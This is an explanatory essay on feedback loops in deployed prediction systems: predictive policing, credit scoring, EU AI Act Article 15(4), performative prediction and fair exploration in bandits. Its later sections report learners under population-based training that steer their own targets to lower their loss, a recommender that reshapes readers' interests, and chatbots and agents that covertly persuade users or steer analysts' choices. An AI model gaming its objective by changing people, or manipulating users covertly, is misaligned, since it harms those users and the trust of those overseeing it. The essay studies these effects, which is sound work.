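Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports reduce the error without removing it. At equal weights, though, the error is only 1.2 percentage points, probably smaller than the errors in most crime statistics. For the two Oakland districts, equal weights would give the busier one 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%. The severe failures occur when nearly all the data comes from officers' own discoveries, so the type of crime matters. Burglary victims usually have a reason to call the police, whereas drug possession has no obvious victim to report it.

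### Correcting for where the patrols went

Under the proposed remedy, after the officer finds an incident, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two colours differ. If A's share of the urn is $x$, the chance of adding a ball for A is $x\,\lambda_A(1-x)$, and for B it is $(1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates and A's share converges to 47.6%.

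In practice, the department discards a larger share of the incidents found in heavily patrolled areas. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either area, but A gets 900 of the next 1,000 patrols. Officers find about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The department discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves about nine from each. A less wasteful version keeps every record and divides each area's count by the probability that a patrol was sent there, so A's 90 incidents count as 100 and so do B's 10. This is importance weighting again, and it has the same weakness, because B's estimate is based on only ten incidents.

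A department can apply the correction without access to the software's internals by filtering the records before entering them. Ensign and colleagues tested this by simulating a year of PredPol in the two Oakland districts 300 times. The filtered allocations were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares, while the unfiltered ones varied widely from run to run and did not converge to those shares.

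The filter depends on equal patrols uncovering equal fractions of crime. If officers find one in five offences in a district where people use drugs on the street, and one in twenty in a district where people use them at home, the corrected system will treat the first district as having four times as much crime even when the true rates are the same. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may fail if discoveries and reports do not track true crime. The department must also know how likely each area was to get a patrol, which is harder if officers choose their own routes. Correcting for patrol frequency removes one source of bias, but any bias from differences in what officers notice or choose to record once they arrive remains.

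### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and elsewhere

The urn model followed an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which ran Oakland's police records of drug crimes through PredPol's published algorithm. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. If police had followed the algorithm's daily predictions for 2011, black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use.

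The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, so that disparity does not require a feedback loop. To study a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra incidents to the data for later days. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose steadily relative to the rest of the city.

Critics objected that PredPol was not used to predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the second simulation does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Even if the records were representative at first, extra detections in targeted places would make them unrepresentative. Lum is right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the 20% increase in detections, which was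 assumed rather than measured from what officers do.

The best field experiment took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed its arrest data in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Each day, officers in three police divisions received maps marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which. The share of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

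Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the places it picked. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Dividing by recorded crime is reasonable if patrols don't affect the crime counts, but if patrols raise those counts, it hides part of their effect.

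Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, had helped develop the algorithm, but the random assignment makes the comparison more credible than a before-and-after study. It is still a weak test for a runaway loop. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report, so the urn model would predict little distortion. The study also compared the algorithm with human analysts, whose choices may have been biased. Because the two methods alternated within the same divisions, any gradual change in the crime records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

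Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people instead of places, is closer to the conditions that the urn model describes. According to Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, the list gave higher priority to people who had more police contact, and officers who followed it increased policing in communities that were already heavily policed. Their account describes a feedback loop in a deployed system, but it does not separate the list's effect from what officers would have done without it.

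Independent evidence is scarce partly because vendors have not released their raw data, as The Markup (2021) points out. Researchers have used simulations instead, and the results depend on the city and the assumptions. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to compare predictive software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high recorded crime. Both methods developed feedback loops. The predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average over the period, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking on bias might reverse in a longer run. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

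None of these simulations can show how strong the loop is in practice, because each has to assume how patrols change the records. More officers may uncover more offences, which would draw further patrols. They may also deter crime, which would reduce reports and send later patrols elsewhere, but the basic urn model leaves this effect out. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols guided by the algorithm were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime at the average level of patrolling, compared with 3.5% for patrols guided by analysts, although the data were too noisy to show that the algorithm did better. If deterrence outweighs discovery for burglary but not for drug possession, the same software could correct errors in where it sends patrols for burglary while amplifying them for drug possession.

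A trial could measure the feedback loop by randomly assigning areas to different patrol levels for months and comparing police records with a separate source, such as a survey of crime victims. Excluding crimes discovered by officers from the data would make such a trial unnecessary, but would not guarantee a fair allocation of patrols. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá, by Akpinar and others, that used only victims' reports. The model included no patrol feedback, but districts where fewer victims went to the police still received fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates justified.

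### Loans that a bank never makes

Lenders face a more extreme form of selective feedback than police do. Police can still learn about crimes in unpatrolled areas from residents' reports, but a lender can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. It trains its next scoring model only on the applicants it accepted.

Suppose a lender breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay, and 90% of a certain group of applicants would repay. The lender makes 20 loans to this group and four borrowers default. The chance of four or more defaults is about 13%. The lender now estimates the repayment rate at 80%, so it stops lending to the group and never sees the repayments that would raise the estimate. If all 20 borrowers had repaid, the lender would have continued, and later defaults would have brought the estimate down towards 90%. The lender therefore corrects an estimate that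 is too high, but may never correct one that is too low.

A lender's accepted customers can be much less likely to default than its applicants as a whole. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) examined 59,593 applications for small consumer loans from Kreditech, a German online lender. Kreditech had accepted 39,579 applicants after scoring and rejected 18,047. It had given loans to the remaining 1,967 without scoring them, so their repayments can be used to estimate the default rate among all applicants. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of the accepted customers. A lender that judged all applicants by its accepted ones would have underestimated the default rate by about 40%.

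In this case the scoring model was useful because it had screened out many people who would have defaulted. But the lender cannot tell from its own records how many good borrowers it also refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that testing a new model on accepted applicants overstates its accuracy because the test leaves out the people whom earlier models considered riskiest.

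Whether a statistical correction works depends on why the outcomes are missing. If the lender based every decision on recorded information, applicants with similar records who did get loans can stand in for some of those who did not. If a loan officer rejected people because of a court judgment that the model never sees, the accepted applicants may differ from the rejected ones in ways that reweighting the recorded data cannot correct. Even in the first case, the training set may have no examples from the riskiest part of the population.

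Kozodoi and colleagues tested several remedies against a sample of randomly approved loans, a form of exploration that few lenders pay for. Inferring the missing outcomes of rejected applicants improved the scoring models only modestly, and better evaluation helped more. They estimated that a lender could raise profit by about 8% if it chose its acceptance rate using a method that accounts for rejected applicants as well as accepted ones. This estimate does not show how many creditworthy people would newly receive loans. The study measured the bias in one lender's data and did not track whether repeated retraining increased it.

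### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses this kind of loop in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which face its strictest product requirements and are classified mainly by their purpose. Article 15(4), which the European Commission reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take appropriate steps to counter any such loops.

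The article does not prescribe a method, so reweighting, random approvals or limiting which records enter the training data could all count as mitigation, depending on the system. It also leaves some doubt about which systems "continue to learn". A credit model that updates itself daily clearly does. A bank that fits a new model once a year on the loans its old model approved is missing the same data, but could argue that each version is a fixed product.

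The rule did not yet apply in December 2026. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, left Article 15 unchanged but set new dates for the high-risk requirements. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products such as those listed in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

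Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, so the rule can apply to the lending case. It mostly does not apply to patrol allocation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* lists systems that predict where and when crimes are likely as outside the high-risk category, provided they do not link the prediction to identifiable individuals. It gives burglary risk in a neighbourhood as an example. A European police force could therefore use the type of software that Ensign and colleagues modelled without having to meet Article 15(4).

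## When deployment changes the people being predicted

In the patrol urn model, an area's crime rate stays the same wherever officers go. But many predictions change the behaviour they are about. If a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it. If a video platform expects a series to be popular and promotes it, more people watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions "performative" and supplies the mathematics that most later work uses. The effect looks to an operator like any other distributional shift, and the usual response is to retrain on newer data. The paper examines what happens when this retraining is repeated.

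### A forecast that changes what people watch

Suppose a platform predicts the average number of hours that subscribers will spend on a series, and publishes its prediction, $\theta$. A high number attracts viewers, so the true average becomes $10 + 0.5\theta$. It also attracts a more mixed audience, so the variance becomes $2\theta$. The platform judges its prediction by mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average, plus the variance:

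$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \left(\theta - (10 + 0.5\theta)\right)^2 + 2\theta .$$

PR stands for performative risk, the loss of a model on the population that results from deploying it.

If the platform starts by predicting 0, people watch for 10 hours on average. It retrains and predicts 10, and the average rises to 15. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, each halving the remaining distance to 20. At 20 the prediction matches the true average, so retraining changes nothing. The loss at that point is 40, and all of it comes from variance.

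If the platform predicts 16, the true average becomes 18. The prediction is then 2 hours too low, which adds 4 to the loss, but the variance is only 32, so the total is 36. The platform gets a lower loss from a less accurate estimate of the average because publishing a lower number makes viewers vary less.

Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model $\theta$. They call $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution map. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss on a person $Z$, they define a performatively stable model and a performatively optimal one:

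$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the population it has produced, with that population held fixed. Finding the optimal model requires judging each model on the population that it would produce. In the example, 20 is stable and 16 is optimal, where "optimal" means only that the operator's loss is as low as possible.

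### When retraining settles

Retraining is more likely to settle if people react weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the reaction by a sensitivity $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the exploration rate $\epsilon$ in the news feed). A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \|\theta - \theta'\|_2 .$$

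$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the data points of one population would have to move to turn it into the other. If each extra predicted hour made every viewer watch half an hour longer, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.5.

The theorem also uses two properties of the loss. The number $\gamma$ measures strong convexity, the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The number $\beta$ measures smoothness, the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. If

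$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

The proof compares the effects of deploying two different models. The populations they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times its size. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the minimum moves by at most the change in slope divided by $\gamma$. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, the models get closer every round. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so every other starting point converges to it.

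In the viewing example, the distance halves each round, which is the rate the theorem would give for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Strictly, the example breaks the sensitivity condition near $\theta = 0$, where the spread of viewing hours changes very quickly. Retraining still converges because the best prediction under squared error depends only on the average. If people reacted more strongly and the average were $10 + 1.2\theta$, the predictions would be 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing.

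That leaves out platforms with a strong influence on their users. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case by splitting the average outcome into a part $s$ that does not depend on the model and a feedback part $b\theta$. In the original example $s$ is 10 and $b$ is 0.5. Hardt adds a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ to the squared error, which shrinks each new prediction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{s + b\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}.$$

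This converges whenever $|b| < 1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. With $b = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the predictions settle at 33.3 hours instead of growing forever. But people who see that prediction watch for 50 hours, so it is a third too low.

Hardt argues that the penalty preserves relative values. If every series has the same $b$, the settled predictions are in proportion to their $s$, which might represent quality, and a ranking based on them is correct. The ranking can be wrong when $b$ differs between series. Suppose one series has $s = 10$ and $b = 0.2$, and another has $s = 8$ and $b = 0.5$. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 12.5 for the first and 16 for the second, so the series whose audience responds more to promotion overtakes the better one. Hardt's formulas cover this case too, and give the operator a way to detect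 it. The first three predictions in the original example were 0, 10 and 15, and the ratio of the two steps, 5/10, is $b$. The operator can then subtract the feedback to recover $s$, provided nothing else is changing how much people watch.

Neither result applies when people react too abruptly to a prediction. Suppose an app predicts congestion on a road on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is above one-half, all drivers avoid the road and congestion is 0. Otherwise they all take it and congestion is 1. No prediction is stable, and an app that retrains on the previous day's traffic alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is wrong every day. Such jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin, where schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff,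 and the actual chance jumps at the cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo look for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that any no-regret learning algorithm reaches such a mixture, however people react. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the data that actually arrived. Gradient descent has this property when the loss is convex, and so does retraining on all past data when the loss is strongly convex, as it is in the road example. A single stable model may not exist when people react strongly, and finding one can be as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast algorithm.

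In the road example, an app that retrains on its whole history ends up predicting about one-half every day. Its squared error falls from 1 to 1/4, and no fixed prediction would have done better on the same days. But the road still jams every other day. The theorem explains why ordinary training methods often stop runaway changes in a model, but it does not show whether the resulting model is good for anyone.

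### Learning and steering

In a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the loss of a new model into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, and let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ be the loss of a model $\theta$ on the population that $\phi$ produced. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}} .$$

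An operator can reduce the learning part by predicting the existing population better, and the steering part by changing the population into one that is easier to predict. The existing viewers watch for 20 hours on average, with a variance of 40, so if the platform changes its prediction from 20 to 16, the loss on them rises from 40 to 56. The resulting change in the viewers then lowers the loss by 20, to 36, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

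Steering can also push people apart. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that without any influence 70% of one group and 30% of the other would click on a political story, and that each group's rate rises by 0.2 points for every point its prediction is above 50% and falls by 0.2 points for every point below. Retraining settles at predictions of 75% and 25%, which are accurate. Predicting 83% and 17% gives the lowest squared error. These predictions are exaggerated, but they move the true rates to about 77% and 23%, and clicks are easier to predict when the rate is closer to 0% or 100%.

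Neither stability nor optimality measures benefit to users. In the viewing example, people watch for 20 hours on average at the stable point and 18 at the optimum, but the loss does not measure whether they are glad they did. An accurate prediction can also do harm. In Perdomo and colleagues' opening example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely. If the default rate is 5% plus half the predicted rate, a stable model predicts 10%, and 10% of borrowers default. The model would look perfectly calibrated in the bank's records, although the bank's pricing caused half the defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces are never evidence against it.

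The gain from steering is limited by how far an operator can move people. The survey describes a measure of this called performative power:

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big) .$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, $z_i$ is what user $i$ does now, and $z_i^{f}$ is what that user would do if the firm made the change $f$. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two behaviours, and the maximum picks the change with the largest average effect. If the viewing platform now predicts 20 and could publish any number from 10 to 20, its power is at least 5 hours per viewer, because a prediction of 10 would lower average viewing from 20 hours to 15. A firm with no performative power can learn to predict its users' behaviour but cannot change it. In the simple market model that the survey reports, power is highest for a monopoly, rises with personalisation,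 and disappears when two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services. Real platforms are rarely interchangeable, since people who switch would lose their contacts and viewing histories.

### Which algorithms steer

Ordinary retraining took the viewing platform to 20, although 16 had a lower loss. Each round fitted the model to the latest data without considering how the next prediction would change those data. Steering could have lowered the loss, but the training method could not exploit that possibility. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this a hidden incentive, and they tested which changes to a training method would reveal it.

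In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner predicts two random targets, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying in the next round. Without influencing the targets, the learner does best by predicting 0 for both, which gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first target adds about 0.25 to its error on that target but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25. Krueger and colleagues count this as failing the test because the learner has made the task easier instead of predicting better.

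Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added a form of meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts the learning process. They used population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners often failed the test when the population was large. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 gets easier targets and a lower error, so the outer procedure copies it, even though nobody changed the loss.

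In the other test, a learner chooses between cooperating and defecting in every round. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and earns a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation would show that it was giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation, as a steering system does. A basic reinforcement learning method again passed by itself but often failed with population-based training.

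Even without an outer procedure, configuring a learner to ignore future rewards did not always stop it from cooperating. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before, and the method attributed that reward to the current action.

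Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that changes its surroundings moves on before it can benefit, and the next learner gets the advantage. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

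They also built a simulated news recommender. Whenever one type of reader was shown an article at the top of the page, that type's interest in such articles increased. Readers also became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it produced larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below. Better predictions therefore do not fully explain the extra change above 60%. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience. Context swapping did not work well here, and they concluded that other remedies are needed.

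These experiments show that two systems with the same objective can differ in how much they steer. They are weak evidence of how often deployed systems do so, because the researchers built the opportunity into each environment. Ordinary training also changed the simulated readers, since removing an incentive to change people does not prevent incidental changes. Companies may create a similar outer procedure without population-based training. If a company tests several versions of a feed on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the most accurate predictions or the most clicks, it could select a version that succeeded by changing its users. A test lasting only one visit would leave less time for such changes.

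### Evidence that people's preferences change

Usage records alone cannot show how much real people change. If crime stories rise from 10% to 30% of what a person reads, that person may have come to like them more, or the feed may have offered more of them. Studies also disagree about whether recommenders narrow what people consume. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that recommenders can broaden what each person tries while concentrating total demand on fewer items, but other studies it reviews found that listening became less diverse over time. These studies measure consumption, which can change while tastes stay the same. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulating film viewers gave higher ratings to action and horror after a recommender had shown them little else, but this doesn't show that real viewers would do the same.

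A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows how easily one could mistake learning for a change in taste. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to get people off the app at night. The platform randomly chose a group of users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

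Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. It had little data on their interest because it rarely showed them such videos, and the campaign supplied the missing data. Changes in what the feed offered afterwards, and differences between users who had previously seen more or less of this content, fit their explanation. The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but not that tastes stayed constant, since a week of celebrity videos might have created new interest. If their explanation is right, a recommender can harm users without steering their tastes, because this one learned a preference that already existed and more people were awake at 3 a.m. as a result.

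Experiments with chatbots measure opinions directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

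The difference probably comes more from how much argument people encountered than from secrecy. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but instructing the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's advantage over champion debaters and professional canvassers came from supplying more information faster. A chatbot that has to wait for a user to bring up economic policy may get few chances to do that. The eight-week trial therefore measures the effect of covert persuasion in everyday use, but a covert argument that lasted a whole conversation could have a much larger effect.

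People may also be easier to influence on questions they have not yet settled. The Ukrainian news report *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* (OBOZ.UA) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task and an AI agent to help with it. The task involved four choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who already held a view switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it and in 6% when the agent agreed. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation mainly their own. Anthropic had made the agents' preferences stronger than normal, so the effect in everyday work may be smaller.

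In earlier experiments on voters, about half of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's success in studies has not carried over to real-world persuasion. Velez and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people can ignore or close a persuasive chatbot. A feed, by contrast, determines what people see before they choose anything.

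None of these experiments directly tests steering by an optimisation system. Velez and colleagues fixed their chatbot's aim in advance, whereas a system that trains on people's reactions, as some chatbots do on users' approval, could learn which approach works on whom. Together, the results suggest that everyday use is unlikely to change settled political opinions much, but they leave the effect of feeds on tastes largely unmeasured. A better test would randomly assign people to a feed trained on immediate clicks or one trained on clicks over several months. Researchers would then measure preferences away from the platform, for example by letting both groups choose from the same unranked list.

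Operators also struggle to tell whether their predictions are changing people, because populations change for other reasons too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving some people predictions that follow an alternating pattern instead of the model's output. For a set period, everyone in one age range might get a "yes" and everyone in the next a "no", and then the two swap. If cases become more common in whichever range is getting a "yes", the predictions are probably the cause. The method worked well on artificial data and on real data with simulated feedback, though it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had no effect. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no datasets in which anyone had detected such an effect. The method also becomes less sensitive as fewer people receive patterned predictions.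 A film site could accept some irrelevant recommendations, but a lender would have to give some applicants risk scores that ignored their records.

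## Who bears the cost of exploration

A lender that gave some applicants risk scores unrelated to their records would be exploring. Those applicants might get a worse decision, and the knowledge gained would mostly help people who applied later. Any exploration can harm some people while mostly benefiting others. The amount of harm, and who suffers it, depends on the rule that decides when to explore. Some of the rules that minimise total harm also place nearly all of it on one group.

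### Two rules for when to explore

A greedy rule never explores on purpose and always takes the option with the best record so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the standard example of how it fails. Suppose one option works for 60% of people and a second works for 40%, and a system tries each once before acting greedily. There is a 16% chance that the first fails its trial and the second succeeds. The first option's average is then 0, while the second's may fall but always stays above 0, so the system never tries the first again.

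A learner therefore sometimes has to take an action that looks worse. Epsilon-greedy, the rule MSN used, gives every user the same chance of getting a random option. But it keeps trying a poor option at the same rate long after the data have shown it is poor, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users unless the operator lowers $\epsilon$ over time.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules instead add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate, as Li and colleagues' news algorithm did. In the version described by Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, the system picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

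$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln(t+1)}{2N_i}} ,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the system has tried it, $t$ is the number of rounds so far, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule favours uncertain options. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and 1,000 people have used the system. One option has an average of 0.5 over 900 trials, and its bonus is 0.09. The other has an average of 0.4 over 100 trials, and its bonus is 0.26. The totals are 0.59 and 0.66, so the next person gets the option with the lower average. If the averages stay the same, this continues until the system has tried that option nearly 200 times. Because the logarithm keeps growing, the system will return to it later, but less and less often.

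Some exploration of this kind is unavoidable. Jung and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret over $T$ rounds always stays below $T^a$ for some fixed $a < 1$, whatever the options are worth, the learner must try every option at least on the order of $\log T$ times. This minimum grows slowly, roughly doubling when the number of users rises from a thousand to a million, but some users still have to undergo those trials.

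### Two groups and one poor option

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study how the cost divides between groups, such as patients of different ages in a drug trial. The regret of group $g$ is the usual regret sum, restricted to the rounds in which a member of that group arrives:

$$R_T^{g} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}(g_t = g)\left(\mu_t^{*} - \mu_t\right),$$

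where $g_t$ is the group of the user at time $t$, and $\mu_t^{*}$ is the expected reward of the best option open to that user. The group regrets add up to the total, so a low total can hide a very uneven division.

The simplest case has two groups of equal size and three options. Option 1 is worth 0.2 and is open to both groups. Group A's best option is worth 0.3 and group B's is worth 0.6, and neither group can use the other's. The system knows the value of each group's best option but has to learn that option 1 is worse. Each time it tries option 1, a member of A loses 0.1 or a member of B loses 0.4, compared with their best option. If the system needs 1,000 trials, running them all on A loses 100 in total, while splitting them evenly loses 250, with 50 falling on A and 200 on B. Option 1 is worth the same to everyone, so a trial on either group is equally informative, and the policy with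 the smallest total loss tests only on A, the group with the poorer alternative.

If each group learned alone, A would need all 1,000 trials, at a cost of 100. The number of trials needed to rule out an option is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between it and the best alternative. B's gap is four times A's, so B would need only a sixteenth as many trials, about 63, at a cost of 25. Sharing data under the lowest-cost policy would reduce B's cost from 25 to 0 but leave A's at 100.

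Baek and Farias prove that this happens for any number of groups and options with normally distributed rewards, provided that one group's best option is worth less than every other group's best. Under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run, that group has the same regret, to leading order, as it would have had alone. They call these policies "arbitrarily unfair". The group's disadvantage in the theorem is only that its best option is worth less, which may or may not coincide with social disadvantage.

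A standard UCB rule produces this outcome without an engineer programming it in. In the example, option 1's bonus grows slowly while nobody tries that option. When the option's total passes 0.3, the next member of A gets option 1, and the new data shrink the bonus again. The total therefore almost never reaches 0.6, where the rule would start testing option 1 on B. In a simulation with slightly different values, B's regret stopped growing after about 200 rounds, while A's kept rising.

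Group B is a free rider in the economic sense. Jung and colleagues show that a learner who can watch another learner explore can keep its own regret constant over time, when it would otherwise grow with $\log t$. Seeing only which options the other learner picks, without the results, may even be enough. Jung and colleagues point to paid services that let advertisers monitor where competitors' ads appear and how many clicks they get.

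The conflict arises only over options that are poor for everyone who can use them. If option 1 were worth 0.4, it would be A's best option. Members of A would use it all the time and B would learn from their results, without either group giving up any reward.

### Bargaining over the trials

To divide the cost more fairly, Baek and Farias use the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash. Each group's gain is the regret it saves compared with learning alone. Nash listed four conditions for a fair agreement:

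- No other agreement makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units in which a group's gains are measured does not change the agreement.
- Removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change it either.

The only solution that satisfies all four conditions maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains. Any policy that leaves a group with no gain makes this sum minus infinity, which rules out the lowest-cost policy.

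In the example, let $q$ be the share of the 1,000 trials that B takes. A's gain is $100q$ and B's is $25 - 400q$. The sum of their logarithms is highest when $q$ is 1/32, so B takes about 31 trials and A takes 969. B's regret is 12.5, half of what it would be if B explored alone, and A's falls only to 96.9. Total regret rises from 100 to 109.4.

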